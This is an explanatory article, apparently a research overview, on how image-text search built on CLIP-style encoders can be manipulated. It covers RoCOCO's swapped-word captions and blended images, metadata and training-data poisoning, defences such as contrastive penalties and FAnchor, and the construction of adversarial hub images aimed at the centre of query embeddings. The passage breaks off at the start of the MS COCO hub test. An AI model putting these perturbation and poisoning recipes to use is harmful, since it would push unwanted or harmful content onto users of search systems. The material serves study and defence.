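# Adversarial retrieval in image-text search: how manipulated items can bring harmful images to people who did not ask for them

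## How image-text search ranks items and where it can be manipulated

Image-text search uses words to find pictures, pictures to find words, or pictures to find other pictures. A shopper who types "red canvas shoes" gets photographs of them, including some whose sellers never wrote those words. Many systems turn each picture and piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and return the items whose vectors are closest to that of the user's request. In adversarial retrieval, someone deliberately adds or alters an item in the collection so that it ranks where it should not. The most worrying case is when a person makes an innocent search and sees a violent or otherwise harmful picture because someone manipulated its rank.

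A query is the user's request, whether text or image, and a benign query neither asks for nor implies harmful content. The gallery is the collection that the system searches. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector, called an embedding.

### How training builds a shared space

Older search engines relied on tags, captions and simple visual features such as colour histograms. The engines that replaced them followed the pattern of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce vectors with the same number of entries, so a computer can compare a picture's vector directly with a sentence's in a common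 set of coordinates, called the shared embedding space.

Training works through the pairs in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N ways of putting an image with a text, and only N of these are real. The procedure adjusts both encoders so that the real pairings become more similar and the other N² − N become less so. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which means that each step set some 33,000 true pairings against more than a billion false ones. For image i the penalty is

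−log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

where s(i,j) is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ is a number that controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. The penalty is near zero when an image's own caption far outscores every other caption in the batch, and it grows as the others catch up. A matching penalty runs the other way, from each text to all the images.

The formula only rewards a true caption for scoring higher than the others in its batch, even if its absolute score is not high. Those others are ordinary material from the web, not items built to deceive the encoder.

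Newer encoders are trained on the same principle. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that handles text, images, audio and video in a single network. Its training contrasts matching pairs with the mismatches in a batch and, where available, with "hard negatives", which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

### From a query to a ranked list

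Before anyone searches, the system runs the gallery through the encoder and stores the resulting vectors. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system computes the cosine similarity between the query q and each gallery item v:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the score. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The system sorts the gallery by this score and returns the first k items. Very large galleries need a faster method. *VL-CLIP* (2025) describes a system on Walmart's shopping site that uses a graph-based index to find the top k by cosine among tens of millions of products without comparing the query with every one.

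In a toy example with three-number vectors, suppose the query "a dog on a beach" has the embedding (2, 2, 1), whose length is 3, and the gallery holds three images.

| Image | Embedding | q · v | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (6, 2, 3) | 19 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.905 |
| Advertisement for a hotel | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.889 |
| Parked car | (3, −2, 6) | 8 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.381 |

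The photograph of the dog ranks first, as it should. Now suppose the hotel's owner changes the advertisement so that its embedding becomes (2, 1.2, 2). One number has changed by 0.2, and the vector has turned by about three and a half degrees. Its product with the query is now 8.4, its length is about 3.07, and its cosine rises to 0.911. The advertisement now ranks first, even though the query, the encoder and the photograph of the dog are unchanged.

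Real embeddings are much longer (3,072 numbers in Gemini Embedding 2) and real scores are much lower. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for ImageBind, an openly available encoder. Images and their true captions had an average cosine of 0.311, while a random image and the captions in general averaged 0.014. Because correct matches score only about 0.3, an attacker's image can outrank a correct one without being close to a perfect match for the query.

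### Directions of search, and how researchers score them

In text-to-image search, the query is text and the gallery holds images. In image-to-text search, the user submits an image and gets back captions. In image-to-image search, such as the "visually similar items" box on a shopping page, the query and the gallery items are all images. The direction of the search determines what a successful manipulation would show the user. If a caption mentioning a gun ranks first in an image-to-text search, for example, the user reads a false sentence but sees no harmful image.

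Retrieval accuracy is usually measured by Recall@k, or R@k. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese image search, gives the standard definition: the proportion of queries for which the correct match is among the first k results. In the toy example, the altered advertisement pushes the dog from first place to second, so the query no longer counts towards R@1 but still counts towards R@2. On MS COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs with about five human-written captions each, Shanbhogue and colleagues report an R@1 of 62.9% for text-to-image search and 78.8% for image-to-text. Even without an attack, then, a strong encoder ranks a "wrong" picture first for more than a third of captions. Some of those pictures would still satisfy a person searching, because the benchmark accepts only the photograph the caption was written for.

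Researchers also use R@10 to measure how often planted items are retrieved, and here a higher score means a more successful attack. An attacker's image with an R@10 of 80% appears in the top ten results for four queries in five. The correct images can still score 80% on the same queries, because one planted image leaves nine of the ten places free. A high R@10 for the correct items is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the gallery.

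### What an attacker can alter

Text is the simplest target. *RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) changed a single noun in each of a set of MS COCO captions, for instance "umbrella" to "gun", and added the altered captions to the gallery to test whether encoders would score them higher than the originals.

Text can also lift a picture. Many systems store a title, tags or a description with each image and let both parts count. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, model such a system with the score

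α × (query · image) + (1 − α) × (query · text)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the picture. An attacker who cannot touch the picture can still raise the second term. Edemacu and Shokri had a language model write candidate descriptions, threw out those that strayed too far from the image's own embedding (a platform might check for that), and kept the one closest to the target query. With every encoder they tried, the planted entry came first for more than 35% of the questions in one benchmark. In another it reached the top two for up to 90% with some encoders. Their aim was to feed false information to a question-answering model, so the experiment is evidence about rank and about false answers, not about harmful pictures.

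An attacker who controls the picture can change what it visibly shows. Park and colleagues blended a photograph with an unrelated one or pasted a patch of the second onto the first, which left edits anyone can see. An attacker can also use a perturbation, a small and bounded change to the pixels that people barely notice. Pixel values are close to continuous, so someone who has the encoder can calculate which tiny change to each pixel would turn the embedding towards a chosen direction, apply it, and repeat. Words can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing halfway between "umbrella" and "gun". Zhang and colleagues used perturbations to make what they call adversarial hubs, single images that rank high for thousands of unrelated queries.

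All of these methods leave the encoder unchanged, but an attacker can also manipulate its training data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) planted misleading captions in the web data used for training, so that the trained encoder returned a chosen image for a chosen text. Security researchers call both kinds of attack "poisoning", but gallery poisoning adds manipulated items to the collection and works on an encoder that behaves as designed. Gallery poisoning is the main subject here, partly because the attacker only needs to get an item into the gallery.

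### Who can add items

In many systems, almost anyone can add an item to the search index. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (Yada, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind Mercari, a Japanese marketplace where members of the public sell to one another. When a seller lists an item, the system automatically computes an embedding for the photograph and adds it to an index of tens of millions. The paper's data for three months of 2024 contained about 853 million listings, which suggests that each could receive very little human attention.

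Pinterest, a social media platform where people save and share images, also uses CLIP-style embeddings in its home feed, search and related-image suggestions, according to *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Part of the model combines a picture and its descriptive text in one embedding, so whoever supplies both can influence the embedding through either one. The model is also trained on these titles and descriptions, though Beal and colleagues discard pairs whose text and image match poorly.

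Web search engines collect images from sites that they don't control. Google tells site owners that it works out what an image shows from computer vision, the alt text (a written description in the page's code) and the page's contents, with the filename as a slight hint. It also warns them against stuffing the alt text with keywords, which is an old, simple form of caption manipulation. Some galleries are only partly open to outsiders. Edemacu and Shokri give the example of news archives, where staff choose the photographs but volunteers may write the captions. If a museum photographs and describes its own collection, outsiders can't supply either the images or the captions.

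### What an attacker may know

A white-box attacker knows the encoder's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves the term for someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the encoder's architecture and parameters but needs neither the existing gallery nor the exact queries. That would count as a "gray-box" attack under NIST's definitions, and the knowledge it requires is much easier to get. Anyone can download CLIP or the model for text, images, audio and video that Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) released in *EmbeddingGemma 2*. If a small company builds its search on such a model, an attacker can download an exact copy of the encoder.

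A black-box attacker, who has no copy of the encoder, can make an item against an available encoder and hope that it also works on the hidden one, which is called transfer. The attacker can also send the hidden encoder many slightly different versions of an item and keep whichever changes help. Large platforms mostly use encoders that are neither fully public nor fully hidden. Mercari began with a public encoder, Google's SigLIP, trained it further on a million of its own image-title pairs, and then compressed the embeddings from 768 numbers to 128. An outsider could get SigLIP but not the version Mercari uses, and how much that protects the platform would have to be tested.

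Attackers also benefit from knowing what people search for. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has a small sample of real queries (0.4% of them in their main test) from one who has only substitutes, such as captions from a public dataset. Neither needs a complete query log, and a couple of dozen plausible searches may be enough for an attack on one topic.

### Two hurdles for a harmful image

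Someone who wants strangers to see a harmful image must make it rank high for a benign query and get it past any content checks the platform applies. Google's SafeSearch, for example, blurs explicit images by default.

A planted image might rank first on cosine similarity and still never appear in the results. On Mercari, the system takes the nearest neighbours as candidates, drops those whose price is far from that of the product on display, and reorders the rest by how well their category fits.

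A perturbation that moves an image's embedding leaves its visible content almost unchanged, so a human moderator would still recognize a photograph of a weapon. But the same perturbation that manipulates the ranking could conceivably also get the image past an automatic filter that uses the same embedding as the search engine.

Most experiments on manipulated galleries address only the first hurdle. Zhang and colleagues built their hubs from randomly chosen clean images in the benchmark galleries. Park and colleagues introduced weapons, but only as words in captions.

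## Swapped words and mixed pictures: the RoCOCO test

RoCOCO is an altered version of the MS COCO test set. Park and colleagues posted it online in 2023 and published a revised version the next year in the workshop proceedings of the European Conference on Computer Vision. They added an altered copy of every item to the gallery, ran the usual queries, and counted how often an altered copy came first. Researchers have since used the captions that mention weapons to study the safety of encoders.

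The ordinary test set has 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions. For image-to-text search, Park's team added 25,000 altered captions, which makes a gallery of 50,000. For text-to-image search, they added 5,000 altered photographs to the 5,000 originals. The queries are the unaltered photographs and captions, so they are benign. The 14 models tested are from 2019 to 2022, so their scores are now out of date.

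### Finding the word that matters least

The aim was to change what a caption means to a reader while moving its embedding as little as possible. Park and colleagues first worked out how much each noun contributes, using a number they call embedding influence, or EI:

EI(w) = 1 − cos( f(C), f(C without w) )

Here C is the caption, w is one of its words and f is the text encoder. The score measures how far the caption's embedding turns when w is deleted. For example, if deleting "tram" leaves a caption whose embedding has a cosine of 0.85 with the original, "tram" has an EI of 0.15. If deleting "umbrella" leaves a cosine of 0.98, "umbrella" has an EI of only 0.02. These numbers are invented, but in one real caption from the test, "umbrella" did have less influence than "tram", although a reader would hardly consider it a minor detail.

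They then replaced the noun with the lowest EI. The original caption scores well because its embedding lies close to the photograph's. Replacing a noun with little influence barely moves the caption's embedding, so the new caption still scores high even though it no longer matches the photograph.

To check this reasoning, they deleted nouns without replacing them and added the shortened captions to the gallery. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model tested, R@1 was 50.10% before the additions. It fell to 42.76% when the added captions lacked their most influential noun, to 38.58% when they lacked a random one, and to 36.04% when they lacked the least influential one. Deleting the least influential noun hurt retrieval the most in all eight models checked this way.

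A word's influence depends on the encoder, but a shared benchmark needs one set of captions. So Park's team computed EI with four models (CLIP, BLIP, VSRN and VSE∞) and replaced the noun that most of them ranked lowest, choosing at random when there was no clear choice. For over 70% of captions, at least two of the four models picked the same word, which the team took as a sign of a common weakness. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because COCO captions are short, and if a caption has only three nouns, at least two of four models must pick the same one.

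### Four kinds of replacement

What goes into the gap varies, and there are four sets of altered captions.

| Caption set | Where the new word comes from | What "umbrella" might become |
|---|---|---|
| Same-concept | The same category of nouns (here, tools) | "rope", "boxes" |
| Diff-concept | A different category, such as food or animals | "pizza", "monkey" |
| Rand-voca | The vocabulary of BERT, a language model from Google | Any word in English letters |
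| Danger | Words about threats to public safety | "gun", "weapon" |

Park and colleagues took the categories from an existing list of 24 and added seven for words it didn't cover. They included the Danger set to see whether models can handle situations where an error might threaten someone's safety, and they mention defence applications where software could mistake a civilian for a threat.

Since the queries are ordinary photographs, a failure on the Danger captions shows the user a false sentence, never a picture of a weapon.

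### Drop rate and RSMS

Park and colleagues report two numbers besides R@1. The drop rate is the share of the original R@1 that the encoder loses once the altered items are in the gallery:

drop rate = (R@1 before − R@1 after) / R@1 before

The Recall Score of Manipulated Samples, or RSMS, is the percentage of queries whose top result is an altered item. The 2023 version used the perhaps clearer name "Incorrect Recall@1". The score counts any altered item ranked first, regardless of what it contains or which photograph or caption it was made from.

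On the Danger captions, R@1 for CLIP ViT-B/32 falls from 50.10% to 42.18%, a loss of 7.92 points and a drop rate of 15.8% (7.92 / 50.10). Out of 5,000 photographs, the number for which CLIP ranked a right caption first fell from 2,505 to 2,109, so altered captions displaced a right answer 396 times. The RSMS is 19.69%, well over twice the loss in points, because it counts every photograph for which an altered caption came first, about 985 in all. In the other 590 or so cases, CLIP had already ranked a wrong caption first, and the altered caption replaced it.

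Some of those "wrong" answers were already valid. *TowerBridge* (2026), a paper on improving CLIP-type encoders, uses an extended answer key for COCO in which 1,261 of the test images have an average of 17.9 valid captions each instead of five. A few altered captions may also be valid. For instance, a Same-concept swap that turned "man" into "person" would leave the caption true.

Half the gallery consists of altered captions, each a near-copy of an original. If an encoder gave the swapped word no weight, every original would tie with its copy, and an altered caption would come first for about half of the queries. An RSMS near 50% therefore means that the swap makes no difference to the ranking. Only a score clearly above 50% would suggest that the new words make altered captions rank higher than the originals.

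### Danger words against random words

The table gives Park and colleagues' results for all 14 models, in per cent. "Fine-tuned" models had further training on COCO's own training captions, and "zero-shot" models did not. ALBEF and BLIP, like CLIP, learned from millions of image-text pairs. The last six rows show models of an older design.

| Model | R@1, original gallery | R@1, Danger | RSMS, Danger | RSMS, random words |
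|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 50.10 | 42.18 | 19.69 | 33.56 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.44 | 44.67 | 18.19 | 31.26 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.04 | 46.48 | 30.16 | 31.72 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned | 77.58 | 63.37 | 20.43 | 26.76 |
| BLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 70.54 | 42.39 | 43.99 | 55.62 |
| BLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 81.90 | 67.81 | 18.92 | 44.06 |
| BLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | 73.66 | 55.93 | 26.54 | 38.62 |
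| BLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 82.36 | 72.37 | 13.73 | 24.00 |
| VSRN | 52.66 | 46.78 | 12.77 | 16.28 |
| SAF | 55.46 | 42.77 | 26.35 | 28.46 |
| SGR | 57.22 | 44.90 | 24.72 | 26.86 |
| VSE∞ (region) | 58.02 | 37.66 | 37.38 | 46.76 |
| VSE∞ (grid) | 59.40 | 39.71 | 35.32 | 48.92 |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid) | 66.06 | 45.39 | 33.07 | 46.08 |

On the Danger captions, RSMS runs from 12.77% for VSRN to 43.99% for BLIP ViT-B without fine-tuning, which is high for such a crude edit. The amount of training data doesn't explain these scores, since CLIP ViT-B/32 and ALBEF have almost the same RSMS even though CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs and ALBEF on 14 million.

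CLIP ViT-L/14's RSMS on the Danger captions looks oddly high. It is about 50% higher than the scores of the two smaller CLIPs, although the model lost only slightly more R@1 than they did. In the 2023 version, the neighbouring Diff-concept score for the same model is 24.07%, which looks oddly low beside the smaller CLIPs' 32.27% and 30.57%. The two entries for ViT-L/14 may have been swapped.

All 14 models ranked random words first more often than danger words. No model reached 50% on Danger, and only BLIP ViT-B without fine-tuning exceeded 50% on random words. If encoders particularly favored weapons, danger words should have ranked first more often than random ones.

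The deletion check allows a sharper comparison. For CLIP ViT-B/32, captions that simply lacked their least influential noun came first for 32.30% of queries, against 19.69% for captions with a danger word. For VSRN the figures are 29.36% and 12.77%, and the gap has the same direction in all eight models that went through both tests. So writing "gun" into the gap typically lowers a caption's score compared with leaving the gap empty. The word counts against the caption, as it should, but often not by enough to bring it below the true ones. (A caption with a missing noun is still true as far as it goes, so ranking it first is hardly a mistake. The comparison only shows which way the danger word pushes.)

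The evidence is less clear when danger words are compared with ordinary nouns from another category, such as "pizza". Five of the 14 models have a higher drop rate on Danger than on Diff-concept. The difference is small for two of them, but SAF's drop rate rises from 14.35% on Diff-concept to 22.88% on Danger, and SGR's from 16.11% to 21.53%. These two models may be especially vulnerable to danger words. For the three CLIP models, "pizza" and "monkey" reduce performance more than "gun" does.

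Park and colleagues suggest that random words confuse the models most because they create combinations that rarely occur in the training captions. It may also matter that many words in BERT's vocabulary refer to things with no distinctive appearance. Guns appear in the encoder's training photographs, so adding "gun" to a caption weakens its match with a picture that doesn't show one. A word like "concurrency" gives the encoder little to compare with the picture, so the match depends mostly on the rest of the caption.

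It is unclear how much the random-word scores depend on the particular words. Fine-tuned BLIP ViT-B had a random-word R@1 of 64.50% and an RSMS of 23.72% in the 2023 version, but 48.44% and 44.06% in the 2024 version. Most of the other models' scores changed by only a few points. The Danger scores are identical in the two versions, so comparing them doesn't show how much a different selection of danger words would have changed them.

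Replacing more words makes the altered captions easier to reject. CLIP ViT-B/32 has an RSMS of 19.71% when two random words are replaced and 5.46% when five are. These results aren't directly comparable with the one-word test, because the replacements weren't limited to nouns of low influence. The older VSE∞ models still rank a caption with five replaced words first for more than a quarter of the photographs. Such captions often kept one correct keyword, such as "motorcyclist", and Park's team took this to mean that models match a few words and neglect the sentence as a whole. They linked this to earlier work which found that models treat captions as bags of words, ignoring their order.

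However, word order evidently does matter to these models. *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (2024) tested CLIP and three other models with several kinds of damaged captions, and shuffling all the words lowered scores the most. Both findings can be true, because an encoder may need a roughly normal sentence to produce a useful embedding and still give very little weight to one noun in it.

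### Blended and patched photographs

For text-to-image search, Park and colleagues call their blended photographs Mix and their patched ones Patch. Mix works pixel by pixel:

altered image = λ × original + (1 − λ) × unrelated image

At λ = 0.9, the unrelated photograph is faintly visible over the original. In Patch, the pasted piece covers a random spot, and λ is the share of the original that stays visible. In one example, the query is for two children in baseball hats, and the top result is a photograph in which the patch hides one boy's face. In another, the query is about a giraffe eating, and an aeroplane is faintly visible in the picture.

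With Mix at λ = 0.9, R@1 for CLIP ViT-B/32 falls from 30.14% to 20.29%, and an altered photograph comes first for 33.55% of queries (RSMS). At λ = 0.6, where the mixed-in picture is much more visible, RSMS falls to 14.34%. The less an image has changed, the more often it ranks above the original, as one would expect of near-copies. It is debatable whether this is much of a failure at λ = 0.9, since the altered photograph still shows what the user asked for, though most people would rather have the clean one.

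Fine-tuning BLIP ViT-L on COCO had opposite effects on the two halves of the test. It cut the model's RSMS on Danger, which alters text, from 26.54% to 13.73%, the second-lowest figure of all. On Mix, which alters pictures, the fine-tuned model has the highest RSMS of the 14 at λ = 0.9 (42.45%), and the version without fine-tuning has the lowest (25.13%). A model that resists altered text therefore does not necessarily resist altered pictures. Park's team suspect that fine-tuning fitted BLIP too closely to COCO.

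To see why the altered photographs do so well, the researchers divided pictures into 16 parts, blacked out one part at a time, and measured how far the embedding moved. Some parts moved it far more than others. In the successful cases, the patch covered something a person would call important, such as a kite or a man's face, but left the parts with the most influence on the embedding in view. The covered parts, like the low-influence nouns in the captions, had less effect on the embedding.

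The introduction to the 2023 version describes a hypothetical malicious user who inserts pornography or hateful content into ordinary pictures. The pictures inserted in the experiment, however, are random, harmless photographs from the COCO test set. Benign queries do bring up the manipulated images, which is closer to the feared case than a caption about a gun. But a violent or sexual picture might not work as well as a random one. It might strongly influence the embedding and pull the whole image away from an innocent query, much as "gun" seems to pull captions away from photographs without guns.

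### How realistic the alterations are

Many of the altered captions are not sentences anyone would write. Park and colleagues give the example "A war on bicycle riding next to a train", in which "war" has replaced "man". The altered images are also unnatural and unlike anything in the encoders' training data. Park's team suggest using language models and image generators to make more convincing material. The oddness would hinder an attacker, because a reader would spot such a caption at once and a simple grammar check might remove it. Danger captions may be less odd, since "a woman holding a gun in the rain" is a normal sentence.

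They also acknowledge that the four models used to pick the words might be at a disadvantage. They found no significant difference between those four and the other ten, and suggest that many models share the same language components. But most of the ten are close relatives of the four, such as other sizes of CLIP or BLIP. Only ALBEF, SAF and SGR belong to other families. Their Danger RSMS lies between 20% and 27%, so the alterations seem to carry over to models that were not used to choose them. This mild form of transfer means that someone who wants to edit captions this way may not need access to the target encoder.

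RoCOCO gives its attacker a large advantage, though, because every altered item starts as a correct answer to the query, and every correct answer has an altered copy in the gallery. To get the same odds, a real attacker would have to find every caption that suits a given photograph, edit each one and upload them all. The test also gives no evidence that an altered caption would come up for unrelated pictures. A caption about a tram with one noun changed will compete for pictures of trams, but not necessarily for pictures of kitchens.

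### Training against altered items

If encoders give the changed word too little weight, the obvious remedy is to train them on changed words. Park and colleagues added two penalties to the normal training of BLIP ViT-B. The semantic contrastive loss deals with captions:

L_SC = ½ × [ cos(altered caption, image) + cos(altered caption, original caption) ]

Training lowers this quantity, so it pushes the embedding of an altered caption away from both the photograph and the true caption. The visual contrastive loss does the same for altered photographs:

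L_VC = ½ × [ cos(altered image, original image) + cos(altered image, caption) ]

The training procedure creates the altered captions and images as it runs, so they don't have to be collected. It selects each word of a caption with a probability of 30%, then either replaces it with a random word from BERT's vocabulary or deletes it, with equal probability. It alters images half of the time, by blending or patching.

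On the random-word captions, R@1 rose from 48.4% to 68.2%, and RSMS fell from 44.1% to 17.5%. Scores improved in both search directions. The visual penalty also helped with altered captions, although it does not act on them. In 2023, Park's team had already trained a VSE∞ model with a simpler version of the semantic loss, which only separated altered captions from photographs. That model improved across the caption sets, including Danger.

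The training restores only part of BLIP's accuracy. Its R@1 of 68.2% is still well below the 81.9% it scored before altered captions were added. The random-word result is also the most favourable one, because the training swaps come from the same vocabulary as the test swaps. Similarly, the blended and patched training images are made in the same way as the test images. An attacker could use fluent false captions or calculated pixel perturbations, which this training didn't cover. Penalising blended and patched pictures might also harm honest users by lowering the ranking of collages and photographs with a logo in the corner.

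### Re-tests in 2026

Several papers reran the Danger captions in 2026, and the original CLIP ViT-B/32 gives nearly the same result each time. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) reports an RSMS of 22.98%, compared with 28.52% for random words, so random words are still more confusing than the Danger words. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) also reports 22.98%, with a very small amount of carefully shaped noise added to CLIP's image embeddings. The two papers share an author and may share code. Both figures are about three points above Park's for the same encoder, so differences of that size between papers probably mean little.

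| Encoder | Source | R@1, Danger | RSMS, Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Park and colleagues | 42.18 | 19.69 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Vo and colleagues | 41.30 | 22.98 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, slight noise | Niazi and colleagues | 41.26 | 22.98 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, final layers fine-tuned | Vo and colleagues | 47.46 | 22.90 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 with FAnchor | Vo and colleagues | 47.52 | 6.77 |

Vo and colleagues propose FAnchor, which leaves CLIP unchanged and adds small networks that process its embeddings. They train these networks on ordinary COCO pairs to move the embeddings of a photograph and its caption towards their average. This is meant to keep what the picture and text share and discard what only one of them contains. FAnchor's RSMS is less than a third of CLIP's, and it does not need the altered captions that Park's repair relies on.

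However, FAnchor finds the right caption hardly more often than CLIP with only its final layers fine-tuned. Their R@1 scores on the Danger captions are 47.52% and 47.46%. When FAnchor fails, it usually returns another image's true caption instead of an altered one. That helps if the altered captions are malicious, but a user who only wants the right answer would notice no difference. The explanation from Vo's team is also a little puzzling. They expect shared representations to depend less on individual words, but an encoder that rejects a caption over one swapped noun must, if anything, give that noun more weight.

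Niazi and colleagues' results show that RSMS can mislead when read alone. When they added heavy noise that was ordinary and unshaped, CLIP found the right caption for only one photograph in 5,000, but RSMS was 25.00%, close to a working encoder's score. They also spell out RSMS as "Retrieval Safety Misalignment Score", which makes a count of altered captions sound like a measure of safety.

Training data may matter more than any of this. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which traces computations inside image encoders, used an OpenCLIP model with the same ViT-B/32 design but trained on DataComp, a different collection of web images and text. The model's Danger RSMS was 11.68%, compared with about 20% for CLIP, though the comparison is rough because the paper describes the metric somewhat differently. Suppressing weapon-related activity in the encoder roughly halved the OpenCLIP model's score.

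None of these papers tested an encoder released in 2025 or 2026. Newer encoders may score better. Gemini Embedding 2, for example, was trained with hard negatives, which serve a similar purpose to the altered captions in the semantic contrastive loss. But a hard negative is seldom a copy of the right answer with one noun changed, and it is still unknown how much such training helps against RoCOCO's captions.

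## One altered image that matches thousands of queries

The altered captions in RoCOCO compete only for photographs that they almost describe, but an adversarial hub can rank high for unrelated queries. In work first posted in December 2024, Zhang and colleagues added a barely visible perturbation to an ordinary photograph and placed it in a gallery of 5,000 pictures. It came first for about 21,000 of 25,000 harmless text queries. The experiment shows that a manipulated image can reach users who make benign queries, but it didn't test harmful images.

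### Popular points in high-dimensional spaces

Hubs also arise without an attacker. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gives the standard account of these natural hubs. It defines N_k(x) as the number of other points in a dataset that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average of N_k is always k, but N_k can be far above k for a few points.

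In one test, they scattered 10,000 points at random and set k to 5. When each point had three coordinates, the most popular point was on about a dozen lists. When each had a hundred, the most popular was on well over a hundred lists, and on several hundred if the coordinates were drawn from a bell curve. Fifty real datasets showed the same tendency, though less strongly.

The popular points are the ones near the mean of the data. With three coordinates, a point's distance from the mean had almost no bearing on its popularity (a rank correlation of −0.018), but with a hundred the correlation was −0.865. In a space with many dimensions, two points picked at random usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the mean. If each is at distance 1 from the mean, they are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the mean is closer to either of them than they are to each other. A point near the mean is likewise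 closer to nearly all the other points than they are to each other. In three dimensions this effect disappears, because 10,000 points fill the space so densely that each has close neighbours.

Real data usually falls into several groups, and then hubs tend to sit near the centre of a group rather than the centre of the whole dataset.

When Radovanović and colleagues ranked points spread evenly around zero by cosine similarity, the hubs vanished, because no direction was more central than any other. But captions don't point evenly in all directions. In ImageBind, the encoder that Zhang's team studied most closely, a random caption has an average cosine similarity of 0.219 with the other captions, whereas an even spread would give about zero. The captions therefore have a central direction, and an embedding can lie close to it.

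Natural hubs occur in real search systems. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, tested four text-to-video search systems, and in each, a few videos came up extremely often while others never appeared. They note that researchers still disagree about what causes hubs.

### The direction that captions share

Zhang and colleagues make a hub on purpose by finding the centre of the queries and moving an image towards it. The attacker first collects n sample queries, computes their embeddings q₁ to qₙ, shortens or lengthens each to length 1, and takes the mean:

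c = (1/n) × Σᵢ qᵢ / |qᵢ|

The attacker then looks for a change to the image that brings its embedding as close as possible to c:

maximise cos( f(x + δ), c ), where no entry of δ is larger than ε

Here x is the original image, f is the image encoder and δ is the perturbation, which has one entry for each pixel value. The limit ε keeps every change small. Neither formula includes the existing gallery, so the attacker doesn't need to know what it contains.

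The mean, c, is a good target because the average cosine between any embedding v and the sample queries equals |c| × cos(v, c). Moving v closer to the direction of c therefore raises its average score across all the queries, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with them one by one. The highest possible average is |c|, which v reaches when it points exactly along c.

The ImageBind figures show how much room this leaves.

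| What is compared (ImageBind) | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A random image and the captions in general | 0.014 |
| A random caption and the other captions | 0.219 |
| A random image and the other images | 0.292 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| An adversarial hub and the captions in general | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions in general | 0.454 |

On average, then, the hub scores higher with a caption it has nothing to do with (0.392) than the right photograph does (0.311).

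One vector can score 0.454 with captions that score only 0.219 with one another because all the captions have a part in common. Each caption's embedding is the sum of this shared part, which lies along c and has length 0.454, and a part of its own, which has length about 0.89 and points in a different direction for each caption. Two unrelated captions match only in the shared part, which contributes 0.454 × 0.454 ≈ 0.21 to their cosine, close to the reported 0.219. An image pointing straight along c would score the full length of the shared part, 0.454.

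The shared part contributes almost nothing to an unaltered image's score. The average cosine of 0.014 means that a random image's embedding lies at about 88 degrees to c. When the right photograph scores 0.311 with its caption, nearly all of that comes from the part specific to that caption, such as the dog or the beach it mentions. The hub gets its score from what captions have in common regardless of subject. Dividing 0.392 by 0.454 gives its cosine with c, 0.86, so the perturbation has moved the image's embedding from about 88 degrees from c to about 30.

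This also explains why the attack works on queries that the attacker has never seen. A new caption has its own part, but the shared part stays the same. The sample only has to provide a decent estimate of c, and averaging the captions largely cancels out their own parts. With the ImageBind figures and randomly chosen captions, the mean of ten captions should lie about 32 degrees from the true centre, the mean of a hundred about 11 degrees, and the mean of a thousand about 4. An error of 11 degrees lowers the score by only 2% of its maximum. Zhang's team found a similar pattern in experiments, where the hub's success levelled off at around 100 sample queries.

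Another test supports this explanation. When the target was the most central real caption in the sample instead of the mean, the hub's R@1 fell from 85.1% to 11.8%. Even a very central caption has a large component specific to its own subject, so an image made to match it is less similar to queries about other subjects. Other ways of averaging the queries worked about as well as the mean.

Zhang and colleagues describe hubs as arising in "central, high-density regions", but it is doubtful that the central regions are dense. Radovanović and colleagues found that in high dimensions hardly any points lie near the centre, and that hubs are unusual because they do. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for the text databases that supply language models with documents. The empty centre helps an attacker because an item planted there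 competes with almost no others. When Li's team placed vectors around the centre of a whole database, the planted items appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results, and when they used the centres of many clusters instead, the figure was about 80%. In both cases the planted vectors made up about 1% of the database, which is far more than a single hub. Their attacker also writes vectors directly into the database, whereas someone who can only upload images has to perturb an image so that its embedding lands in the right place.

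### The test on MS COCO

Zhang's team ran their main test on the ordinary MS COCO test set. They made 100 hubs, each from a randomly chosen photograph and 100 randomly chosen captions. For each hub, they added it to the gallery and ran all the test set's captions as queries.

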